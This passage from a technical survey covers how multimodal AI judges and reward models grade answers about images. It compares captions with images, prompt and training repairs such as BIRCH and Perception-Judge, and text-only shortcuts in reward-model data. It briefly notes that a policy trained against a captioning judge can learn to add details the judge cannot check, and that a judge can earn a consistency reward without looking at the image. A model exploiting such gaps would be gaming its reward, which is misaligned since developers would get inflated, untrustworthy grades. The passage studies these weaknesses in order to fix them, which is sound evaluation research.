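With $r = 0.75$, $m = 0.20$ and random guessing ($g = 0.5$), the judge is right on 85% of pairs. If it picks the more detailed answer whenever the caption doesn't help, and that answer is false in 70% of such cases, then $g$ falls to 0.3 and accuracy to 81%. A stronger language model might raise $g$ by guessing better from the wording, but only a better caption can raise $r$.

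Long answers make the problem worse because they contain more details that the caption might omit. If a caption has a 90% chance of covering each detail, and these chances are independent, it has only a 59% chance of covering all the details in an answer with five.

### Adding a caption to the image

Zou and colleagues observed this failure with the photograph of the park. The judge first wrote a caption, which did not mention whether the park's name was visible. It then graded the answers and accepted the invented name. In this experiment the judge had both the caption and the photograph, but it did not use the photograph to check whether the name was visible.

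Adding captions made little difference overall. Across eight judges on MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench, accuracy rose in eight of the 16 cases and fell in the rest, with changes between −1.8 and +1.5 points. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66.45% to 65.79% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.12% to 59.36% on VL-RewardBench. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 1.5 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge, while LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 1.5.

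In the examples Zou and colleagues studied, captions led judges to accept details they couldn't verify. When a judge instead wrote its own answer as a reference, it tended to reject correct details that were missing from the reference. Both texts were written without access to the candidate answers. References built from those answers are meant to fix this.

These results do not show how well a judge would do with the caption alone. MLLM-as-a-Judge would also be a poor benchmark for finding out, because removing the image lowers GPT-4o's score by only one point. A judge with a useless caption could therefore score almost as well as one with the image. To test a caption, a developer needs pairs that the judge can't grade well from the answers alone.

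### How much a caption preserves

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured the loss with questions chosen to require the image. The benchmark has 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 for each of its 657 images. The images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. Yang and colleagues had a language model try each question ten times without the image, and discarded questions on which its accuracy exceeded a threshold slightly above chance.

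The model under test writes a caption without seeing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers them from the caption. Except on yes/no questions, it may choose "Cannot answer from the caption." The benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $1/K + 0.05$ for declining, where $K$ is the number of ordinary options. With four options, declining earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from guessing. A caption that leaves something out therefore loses fewer points than one that leads to a wrong answer.

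The next table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when Qwen2.5-72B answered from a model's captions instead of the model itself answering from the images.

| Captioner | Photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Robot scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
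| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

A model that answers questions well can still write poor captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were only 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when Qwen answered from their captions. The paper's abstract reports a difference of up to 32% between "nearly identical" models, but that figure comes from comparing GPT-5 with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were already about 9 points apart when they answered from the images.

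Part of the loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B rather than the captions. When Yang and colleagues compared several text-only models on the same captions, Qwen was slightly less accurate than GPT-5. They chose Qwen because it was about a hundred times faster.

Longer captions help only up to a point. When the prompt asked for a detailed description instead of a very short one, average caption length rose from 21 to 317 words and results improved by an average of 34 points across question categories. Asking for a very long caption raised the length to 471 words but added less than half a point. Giving the captioner a list of topics to cover made the captions worse in 23 of 25 categories. Models tended to fill in the list like a form, with little detail under each heading.

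Researchers still use this method to compare captioners. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), a fixed language model answers questions from CaptionQA and four other benchmarks using captions written without access to the questions.

### When twelve words are enough

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used GPT-5.5 to judge whether a model had answered a question as if a blank or wrong image were the right one, which counts as a mirage. GPT-5.5 graded the responses from captions of at most 12 words. As a check, the researchers also had it grade them from the images instead and compared the verdicts.

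The two sets of verdicts agreed 98.0% of the time in a first run on 1,500 responses, and 97.9% of the time in a larger run on 12,000 responses from four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image the model received | Agreement | Mirage only with the image | Mirage only with the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 99.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong image from another field | 98.3% | 22 | 45 |
| Wrong image from the same field | 95.5% | 66 | 113 |
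| All | 97.9% | 93 | 162 |

Such short captions work because the judge's question is coarse. To decide whether a response about a chest X-ray fits an image of a receipt, the judge only needs to know that the image is a receipt. The captioner's instructions were to name the type of image and its main subject, and to leave out medical findings and any text in the image. CaptionQA's questions, by contrast, cover colors, positions and the contents of tables, which captions of about 20 words mostly omit.

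The blank images also raise the average, since a caption can describe them completely. Without them, agreement is 96.9%. Agreement is lowest for wrong images from the same field, where one short caption might fit both the wrong image and the right one.

When the verdicts disagreed, the judge found a mirage only with the caption in 162 cases and only with the image in 93. This difference is probably due to the grading rules, under which a response about a wrong image doesn't count as a mirage if it describes what that image really shows. When a response correctly describes a detail that the caption lacks, the judge may conclude that the model made it up. In the park example, by contrast, the judge accepted a detail missing from the caption. A developer therefore can't assume that captions make a judge more lenient or more strict, because the effect depends on how the judge treats details it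 can't check.

The overall effect was small, with the judge labeling 32.2% of responses as mirages when given captions and 31.6% when given images. High agreement doesn't make the verdicts correct, because the same model could make the same mistake both times. When people labeled 420 responses from a separate set, the caption-based judge's chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.628, and it labeled too many responses as mirages. Since the judge's mirage rate was almost the same with images, the captions probably explain little of this excess.

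Two other features of the test limit what it shows about ordinary grading. The researchers did not repeat the comparison for responses to the correct image, which make up most of what a judge normally grades. And for more than half of the captioned images, the captioner also received other questions and answers about the image as clues to its content, which most pipelines don't provide.

### Deciding whether a caption will do

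A caption can replace the image if the developer knows in advance which details will decide the grades, and the captions state those details correctly. This is realistic for a question such as whether a photograph shows a receipt, and often for product pages. It is much less realistic for open-ended answers about counts, positions or small objects, because each answer can raise a detail that the captioner didn't expect. Captions are especially risky when the grades are used as rewards, since the policy can learn to add details that the judge can't check. If the reward depends on the policy's own description of the image, the policy also controls the evidence that the judge uses to grade it.

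Before relying on captions, a developer can run a check on a few hundred pairs of answers from the intended task:

1. People verify the labels against the images. At least half of the pairs should have a false statement in the more detailed answer, so that the judge can't succeed by preferring detail.
2. The same vision-language judge grades every pair with the image, with the caption alone, and with neither.
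3. The judge grades the pairs again with captions from other images. If few verdicts change, it is ignoring the captions and grading the wording of the answers.
4. Someone reads the captions for the pairs where the image and the caption led to different verdicts, and records whether the deciding detail was missing or wrong.

If the captions mostly leave details out, the developer can ask the captioner for the missing kind of detail, though the CaptionQA results are a reason to keep the list of topics short. The developer can also let the judge answer "cannot tell from the caption" and send those pairs to a judge that has the image. If the captions mostly get details wrong, longer captions won't help, and the developer needs a better captioner or the image itself.

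As with the image reliance score, the margin of error depends on how many verdicts change. If 20 of 200 verdicts change, the margin is about 4 points either way, and a developer who can't accept a loss of that size needs more pairs.

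## Making a judge check answers against the image

A developer can change how a judge uses the image it is given. New instructions cost almost nothing, a second model call roughly doubles the cost of each verdict, and retraining takes new data and several expensive processors. It makes sense to try them in that order and stop when the judge is good enough for the task.

### New instructions

Lee and colleagues tried two prompts on three of their judges. The simple one adds an instruction to verify the question, image and answer. The structured one has the judge break the task into criteria and inspect the question, image and answer in turn before scoring. They also tested a prompt that only describes what each score from 1 to 10 means, which shows how much a prompt edit unrelated to the image can change the results.

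The table gives each judge's average over the benchmark's nine alterations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high average means the judge's scores fell when something essential was missing or wrong and stayed steady when the change was harmless.

| Judge | Original prompt | Score descriptions | Simple instruction | Structured inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
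| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Qwen3-VL gained 0.066 from the structured prompt, several times what it gained from the score descriptions. LLaVA-Critic got worse with the simple instruction. It gained 0.006 with the structured prompt, but that is smaller than the 0.016 it lost with the score descriptions, so the gain may not be a real improvement.

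Some results changed more than the averages, for better and for worse. With the structured prompt, LLaVA-Critic's Bias-Deviation for a black image rose from 0.238 to 0.453, so it lowered its scores almost twice as far. But its stability fell from 0.864 to 0.735 when Lee and colleagues printed words from the question onto the image, which should not affect the scores. Some of the improvement with black images may therefore have come from its scores moving more in general.

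GPT-5 mini had a similar trade-off. Its Bias-Deviation for a black image rose from 0.111 to 0.372, while its response to an unrelated question weakened from 0.995 to 0.852. Even with the better prompt, it would lower an answer's score from 9 to only about 6 when the image was black.

In the appendix, Qwen3-VL rises from 0.214 to 0.635 on unrelated images with the simple instruction. The main results give the starting value as 0.529, which seems to be swapped in the appendix with the value for a missing question, so the real gain is probably about 0.1.

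These figures describe how a judge reacts to a missing or wrong image, not how often it picks the better answer. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, measured accuracy with a stricter prompt. The judge has to write out five steps:

1. Describe what the images show.
2. List the claims in each answer that it can check.
3. Compare each claim with the description.
4. Compare the two answers on each grading criterion.
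5. Give each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The description comes first because attention to the image tends to decline as a model writes more text. Kumar and colleagues tested the prompt on an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B, with 500 pairs of answers to questions that require reasoning about images. Accuracy was 53.4% with an open-ended prompt and 55.1% with this one, a gain of eight or nine pairs. If a fifth of the verdicts changed between the prompts, the standard error of the gain would be 2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

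The steps also let the judge grade the wording. In step 3, the judge compares claims with its own description, which can omit the disputed detail just as a caption can. But the judge has already read the answers, so it can describe the details on which they differ. Step 4 uses seven criteria for this kind of question, including clarity, depth, completeness and helpfulness. An answer can appear to meet these four even if the judge never looks at the image, as with the common rubric that favored the invented park name.

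### Answering the question first

A developer can also have the judge first write its own answer to the question, then compare both candidates with that answer. This takes one extra call. Zou and colleagues tested the method, and it worked in the park example. The judge wrote that no sign gave the park's name and, with that sentence in its context, rejected the answer with the invented name.

GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. Its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where people preferred the less detailed answer, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the larger group where they preferred the more detailed one.

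The drop comes from the judge rejecting correct details that its own answer doesn't mention. In one example, a candidate correctly describes the position of a traffic sign, but the judge rejects the statement as unsupported by the image because its own answer left the position out. A judge can't use a short reference answer to tell a false detail from a true one that the question didn't ask for, and a judge that treats both as errors will prefer short answers.

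Whether this method helps depends on how often detail is misleading. By the earlier formula for the mix of pairs, GPT-4o does better with its own answer as a reference when the less detailed answer is better in more than about 46% of pairs. That share is 32% in MLLM-as-a-Judge. The method raised accuracy for only three of eight judges on that benchmark, but for six of eight on VL-RewardBench, which includes many questions designed to expose hallucinations.

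GPT-4o's score on the measure used earlier to compare it with Phi-4 (the sum of the two accuracies minus 100) rose only from 11.6 to 12.5 points. The reference made the judge less likely to favor detailed answers but not much better at telling true details from false ones.

### Correcting the candidates before comparing them

BIRCH, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, builds the reference from the candidates themselves:

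1. The judge checks each answer against the image. It corrects statements that conflict with the image, removes unsupported ones with an explanation, and keeps the rest.
2. It merges the two corrected answers into one reference.
3. It compares each original answer with the reference and picks the better one.

In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the photograph can't confirm the model. If the answer had also given a sign's position correctly, that detail would have stayed in the reference. Each detail in the answer should therefore be confirmed, corrected or removed in the reference, so the judge no longer has to infer what an omission means.

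The table shows accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in percent. The last two columns cover only the pairs where people preferred the less detailed answer.

| Judge | All pairs, plain | All pairs, BIRCH | Less detailed better, plain | Less detailed better, BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 75.8 | 26.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 75.1 | 29.3 | 50.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 52.0 |
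| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 71.2 | 33.3 | 46.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 63.1 | 39.1 | 44.4 |

Unlike the simpler reference, BIRCH also helped when the more detailed answer was better, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.3% to 90.1%. The sum of GPT-4o's two accuracies minus 100 rose from 11.6 to 35.4 points, so it did not merely trade one kind of error for another. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4o rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, and all eight judges improved on both benchmarks.

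Zou and colleagues used their corrected labels for every method, so the comparison with the plain judge is fair, but the 75.8% is not comparable with scores published on the original labels. The gain would probably be smaller on the original labels, because the annotators sometimes chose the answer with the visual error, and a judge that rejected that answer would be marked wrong.

The judge corrects and merges the answers in a single call, so BIRCH needs one more call than plain grading. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds on one A100 graphics processor.

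GPT-4o with BIRCH still chose the wrong answer in 54.7% of the pairs where people preferred the less detailed one. Two of the published failures show how this happens. In one, the correct figure was 5,200 million and a candidate gave 5.2 million. The judge did not correct the error and copied it into the reference, where it counted as evidence. In the other, the balloon question, the reference was sound, but the judge still picked the more informative answer, which never named what was inside. A better correction step would prevent only the first kind of failure.

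Zou and colleagues checked the references by having GPT-5 score their correctness. The original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21, compared with 4.38 for references by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 3.74 for references by the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B. But GPT-5 is itself a judge, and it may score the references higher because they are detailed. A developer can check more directly by having people compare a few dozen references with the images.

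### Training on answers with one visual error

If a judge knows what the image shows but doesn't use it, training can reward it for doing so. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* presents a trained judge called Perception-Judge. Its training data start from MMPR, a public collection of preference pairs, and the researchers build each example in three steps:

1. A model compares the preferred answer with the known solution, and the researchers keep only the answers that match.
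2. The model lists three to six visual details that matter for the question but do not appear in it, such as a count or a color.
3. The model changes some of those details to write the two kinds of altered copy described earlier, one with only a visual error and one with a mistake in the reasoning as well.

The researchers discard copies whose final answer is still right. About 3,000 examples remain. Nearly half are general questions about photographs, and the rest cover science, mathematics, receipts, maps and image quality.

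The judge scores the three answers, and the scores determine their ranking. The correct answer should come first, the copy with only a visual error second, and the copy with both errors last. The reward is the fraction of the three pairs of answers that are in the right order, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and a fully reversed one gets 0.

The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge writes five verdicts on the same three answers, and the method compares each reward $R_i$ with the other rewards in the group:

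$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes verdicts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It needs no human labels, because the researchers know which answers contain errors.

A judge gets a reward of 2/3 if it ranks the visually wrong copy above the correct answer and the worst copy last. It gets the same reward if it ranks the correct answer first but swaps the two wrong copies. Only the first mistake would mislead a developer who uses the judge to pick the best answer, so penalizing that mistake more might work better.

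The researchers trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B this way and tested it on answers from MLLM-as-a-Judge that they had altered to contain a visual error. The judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. Most of the drop came from cases where the judge had read the image correctly but followed the answer anyway, which fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of pairs. Errors from misreading the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%.

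The gains on ordinary answers are much smaller. On the benchmark's original pairs, excluding ties, agreement with people rose from 62.3% to 64.5%. It rose from 66.3% to 69.1% for a version based on Qwen3-VL-4B, and from 69.4% to 70.9% for one with 32 billion parameters. Real answers differ in many ways besides a single visual detail, and the human labels also reflect style preferences.

An ablation suggests that the altered answers explain little of even this gain. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter judge on equal amounts of different data:

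| Training data and reward | Agreement with people, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% |
| Altered answers, rewarded pair by pair | 64.4% |
| Altered answers, rewarded for the whole ranking | 64.8% |

Ordinary pairs produced 1.8 of the 2.5 points. The comparison doesn't cover the test with visual errors, where the altered answers should matter most, so it doesn't show how much those answers contributed to the fall from 23.5% to 14.3%.

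The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter judge on eight H100 processors and used proprietary models to write the altered answers by editing existing ones. The judge grades in a single call, which saves money over many verdicts. But the edits may leave traces in the wording, and a judge could learn to spot those traces instead of checking the image. To rule this out, a tester can run the detection probe without the image. Accuracy should fall to about 50% if the judge isn't relying on the traces.

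### Training a judge to follow the five steps

Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B to follow their five-step prompt. They first trained it on examples of the reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward is up to 0.2 for the right format, plus 1 for choosing the answer people preferred and 1 for consistency.

The consistency check swaps the labels of the two answers, both in the input and in the judge's notes from the first three steps. It then deletes the comparison and scores and has the judge write them again. The judge earns the reward if it still prefers the same answer under its new label. Before this reward was added, the judge chose the answer labeled A about twice as often as the one labeled B, although each was correct equally often. Training with the reward brought the choices close to even.

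Multimodal RewardBench 2, the benchmark used to test the judge MJ1, has four parts with 1,000 pairs each. Three involve generated images: making an image from text, editing an image, and writing text interleaved with images. Only the fourth, Multimodal Reasoning, covers answers to questions about images.

| Judge | Multimodal Reasoning | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, before training | 57.3% | 58.5% |
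| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| MJ1 | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |

MJ1 beats Gemini 3 Pro on the overall average because it scores higher at judging image generation and editing. On answers about images, it is 3 points behind. Its 19-point gain on those answers is still large for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The prompt alone added less than 2 points, so nearly all of the gain came from training on 70,000 examples, 20,000 of which were answers about images.

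A judge can earn the full consistency reward without looking at the image. For example, a judge that always prefers the more detailed answer keeps the same preference when the labels change. Kumar and colleagues concede that a judge could write consistent reasoning that has nothing to do with the image. They argue that this would be hard to sustain, because the judge has to state its observations first, and that the reward for correct choices penalizes it whenever the text is misleading. This works only if the training data contain enough pairs in which the better answer can't be identified from the text alone.

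As evidence, they ran the untrained model with the correct image, a blank image and an image from another example. Consistency was highest with the correct image and lowest with the image from another example, and accuracy fell toward chance with either replacement. The untrained model's reasoning therefore responds to the image, but finding out how much of the 19-point gain depends on the image would require the same test on the trained judge.

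### Judges that crop and zoom

Some recent judges can take a closer look at an image, because a better prompt or reward can't help when a detail is too small for the judge to see. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to decide when to use tools while it grades. The model can enlarge part of an image, retrieve pages from a long document, or check whether an answer follows its instructions. The paper reports an average improvement of 16.2% on reward-model benchmarks and 9.6% on tasks that need tools.

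*Agent0-VL* (2025) scores each step of other models' reasoning with a verifier that can use tools. Using these scores to choose among the models' solutions improved results by an average of 7.3% across several models. The verifier in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) selects from a set of scoring functions for each answer. It is instructed to include a visual check in almost every case, with a separate version for charts and documents, and to add an exact match for counts or a numerical tolerance for estimates. Several of these functions need a reference answer, which open-ended questions usually lack.

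A record that a judge zoomed in on an image doesn't prove that it used the crop. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions using crops. One received each crop it requested, and the other received only a line of text saying the image had been skipped. With 65,000 training examples, the version without crops scored 1.4 points higher on average across six benchmarks. On three tests of fine detail in large images, the original model answering directly beat the version that received the crops.

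Shao and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the text of the request, in which the model states where to look and what to find. They also cite earlier work in which only 57% of crops contained the relevant object. They tested models that answer questions, whereas a judge may depend more on its crops because an answer can name a particular detail to check. Still, the result is a reason to test the crops separately, by replacing them with blank or wrong ones while keeping the full image.

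A developer can also check whether each crop contains the evidence needed. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) does this while training a model to answer questions. A separate vision-language model labels the evidence in each crop as insufficient, partial or sufficient, and the label feeds into the reward. For a tool-using judge, these labels would show whether a wrong verdict came from cropping the wrong part of the image or from ignoring evidence in the crop. Labeling requires another model call for every crop, and the labeling model can also misread the image.

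### Spending a fixed budget

The published gains can't be ranked because the studies used different base models, pairs and labels. A team has to run its own comparison, which takes few resources compared with the grading itself.

Suppose a team grades 100,000 pairs of photo descriptions a month and has $3,000 for the first month. In this invented example, a plain verdict costs 1 cent, a BIRCH verdict costs 2 cents, and people charge $1 to check a pair against its photograph.

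The team first pays people $400 to check 400 pairs of answers. In half of the pairs, the more detailed answer contains a false visual detail. Running the plain judge, the five-step prompt and BIRCH on these pairs costs about $16. If the prompt does as well as BIRCH, the team can use it for slightly more than the plain judge costs, since its output is longer.

Suppose instead that the prompt changes little, and that the plain judge and BIRCH perform as they did for GPT-4o. The team could spend $2,000 on plain verdicts for 200,000 pairs or on BIRCH verdicts for 100,000. If the less detailed answer is better in 32% of pairs, the plain judge would wrongly choose the more detailed one in about 47,000 pairs, or 24% of its data. BIRCH would make this error in about 17,500 pairs, or 18% of its smaller set. The smaller set is better for training a policy, because the extra 100,000 plain verdicts would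 repeat the same error at the same rate.

Retraining the judge is worthwhile only if the team grades for long enough. BIRCH adds $1,000 a month to the cost of grading without it. If data, processors and staff time for a trained judge cost $6,000, the trained judge pays for itself after six months, provided it matches BIRCH's accuracy in a single call. But $6,000 is too much for the first month's budget, and the team doesn't yet know whether training would fix its judge's errors.

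The team can check whether the judge misreads the image by asking it directly about the disputed details in the pairs that BIRCH got wrong. If it usually answers correctly, training on altered answers is a reasonable next step. That training is less promising if the judge misreads the details, because Perception-Judge's training reduced misreadings much less than it reduced errors about details the judge could read correctly.

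### Testing the repaired judge again

A repair changes the judge, so its old test results no longer apply. The team should hold back some of the checked pairs while it chooses a method, because the winner of a comparison tends to look better on the pairs that selected it. It should then repeat the earlier tests on the whole pipeline:

- **Removing the image.** The tester has to remove it from every call, including the correction step in BIRCH. Accuracy should rise more with the image than without it. If both rise equally, the judge has probably become better at reading the text.
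- **Editing the image.** After a counterfactual image edit, the verdict should change. With BIRCH, the merged reference should change as well. If only the reference changes, the judge read the edit and then ignored it.
- **Injecting a visual error.** A different model or a person should write the altered answers, so that a trained judge can't recognize the style of its training data.
- **Sorting pairs by detail.** Accuracy should rise where the less detailed answer is better, without a matching fall where the more detailed one is. GPT-4o failed this test when it used its own answer as a reference.
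- **Making harmless changes.** The tester can swap the order of the answers, rotate a photograph slightly or pad an answer with filler. The structured prompt made some judges less stable under such changes, so an improvement on black images alone is not enough.

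## Training a reward model that does not learn from text alone

A reward model needs the same tests as any other judge, and its training data need testing too. If something in the wording reveals which answer people chose, the model can fit its preference pairs without using the image. A pattern in the wording is a text-only shortcut if it predicts the labels in one dataset but fails in others.

### From pairs to a score

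To build a reward model, developers usually take a vision-language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and add a small layer that outputs a number. They train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. If $R(Q, I, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $Q$ about image $I$, the gap between the preferred answer $y^c$ and the rejected answer $y^r$ is

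$$\Delta = R(Q, I, y^c) - R(Q, I, y^r)$$

The model's probability that people prefer $y^c$ is $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training over $N$ pairs minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(\Delta_i)$$

When the gap between the two answers' scores is 0, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, the model gives it a 95% chance, and the loss is 0.05. The loss depends only on the gap, so it doesn't change when an image shifts both scores equally.

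### A text part and an image part

Any reward model's gap can be split in two. Suppose the model scores the same question and answers with many random images. The average gap is the text part, $T$, and whatever the correct image adds to it is the image part, $V$:

$$\Delta = T + V$$

During training, the push to increase the image part of a pair is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial V_i} = 1 - \sigma(T_i + V_i)$$

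This gradient weight is 0.50 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.12 at 2 and 0.05 at 3. It depends only on the size of the gap, not on whether the gap comes from the text or the image. If the model learns a text shortcut that contributes 3 points to the gap, the training signal for using the image falls to a tenth of its starting value. Visual evidence that adds 1 point to the gap lowers the loss by 0.38 when the text contributes 0 points, but by only 0.03 when it contributes 3.

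The training signal doesn't disappear if the shortcut sometimes fails. Suppose a cue in the wording points to the preferred answer in 95 of 100 pairs. A model that uses only this cue has the lowest loss when the text part is about 2.94 in those 95 pairs and −2.94 in the other 5. The gradient weight is then 0.05 for each of the 95 pairs and 0.95 for each of the 5. The total is 9.5, down from 50 at the start, and half of it comes from the five misleading pairs. What the model can still learn about images therefore depends heavily on whether those five pairs are labeled correctly.

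*Same Reward, Different Skills* found a similar effect in models trained to answer questions. Adding a caption that gave away the answer reduced the gain from training by nearly two thirds, although the images and the reward stayed the same.

### Three datasets, with and without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested whether reward models learn such shortcuts in practice. They used three public datasets that differ in how their builders made the pairs:

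| Dataset | Training questions | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 79,258 | GPT-4V rated four answers to each question |
| POVID | 16,336 | Hallucinations added to correct answers produced the rejected ones |
| RLHF-V | 5,265 | People corrected errors in a model's answers |

They trained a separate reward model on each dataset, starting from InternVL2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained the rest of the model. No image appeared in both the training and test data. The researchers repeated the experiment with the images removed from training, testing or both. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, at judging new pairs from its own dataset.

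| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| Without | Without | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| Without | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| With images | Without | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points on average. The losses are about as small as the image reliance scores of prompted judges, but these models were trained on the same kind of pairs they were tested on. The largest loss, 4.6 points, came from removing the images from the VLFeedback model's input at test time, so that model had learned to use them to some extent.

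High accuracy without images could also mean that the better answers really were better written. A model that had learned to recognize good writing should do well on other datasets too, so Li and colleagues tested each model trained with images on all three:

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
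| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on a model's own dataset to 68.1% on the others. The POVID model went from a perfect score on its own dataset to slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of data doesn't explain the differences. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 questions, the model still averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on all of VLFeedback and 53.9% for the POVID model.

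### When the shortcut fails

A drop on other datasets could have many causes, such as unfamiliar questions. To isolate the influence of text, Li and colleagues trained a text-only model on the same pairs and used it to divide each foreign test set in two. One part contains the pairs that the text-only model gets right, and the other contains those it gets wrong. They call the difference in the ordinary model's accuracy between the two parts Shortcut-Failure Degradation:

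$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only right}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{text-only wrong}}$$

If the ordinary model's mistakes were unrelated to the text-only model's, the value would be 0. Across the six combinations of a training set and a test set from a different dataset, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. The models trained with images therefore tended to fail on the same pairs as the models trained without them.

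Wrong labels in the test set can also produce a positive value, because both models appear to fail on the mislabeled pairs. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and each model picks the truly better answer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The ordinary model would agree with the labels on 78% of the pairs where the text-only model also agreed with them and on 62% of the others, a difference of about 17 points without any shared shortcut. Wrong labels could explain the lowest value in the study, but the average is too high to come from a plausible number of them.

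### Where the shortcuts come from

In POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with added hallucinations, which often describe things unrelated to the question. Suppose the question is what color a bus is. The preferred answer is that it is red, and the rejected one adds that a man with a briefcase is waiting beside it. A model can reject the second answer because it mentions the man, without checking whether he is in the image. Such a model would also reject a true and useful detail in another dataset. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded two answers to one POVID question, both the ordinary model and the text-only model stopped favoring the correct one.

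The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in POVID, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore be right on about 68% of POVID pairs but only about 32% of RLHF-V pairs. This could be one reason the POVID model did so badly on RLHF-V.

The text-only models had also learned cues other than length, such as the unnecessary descriptions in POVID. Their accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues removed pairs from each test set until the preferred and rejected answers were balanced in length. Correcting scores for length during training may not help. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, divided each score by the logarithm of the answer's length and found no improvement.

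Shortcuts can also arise when different models write the preferred and rejected answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier could easily tell two language models' answers apart by features such as bold text. If the stronger model writes most of the preferred answers, a reward model can learn to recognize that model's style. For *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a new preferred answer whenever the original scored low or barely beat the rejected one. This makes the preferences clearer, but it may also teach the reward model to favor GPT-4o's style.

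In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by having one randomly chosen model write all the candidate answers to a question. GPT-5.2 then scores the answers using a known correct answer. A reward model trained on 50,000 pairs from this data reached 77.5% across three benchmarks, while one trained on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, whose answers came from several models, reached 71.2%. The two datasets also differ in their questions and labels, so the shared writing style may not explain the whole gain.

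Better image input helps to a limited extent. Li and colleagues varied the maximum number of patches the model could divide an image into. More patches improved the POVID and RLHF-V models' accuracy on other datasets, but going from 6 to 12 barely reduced the influence of the shortcuts.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the text gets wrong

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose uses a text-only model to find the pairs where the image matters:

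1. Two copies of the same model train side by side on the same pairs, one with the images and one without.
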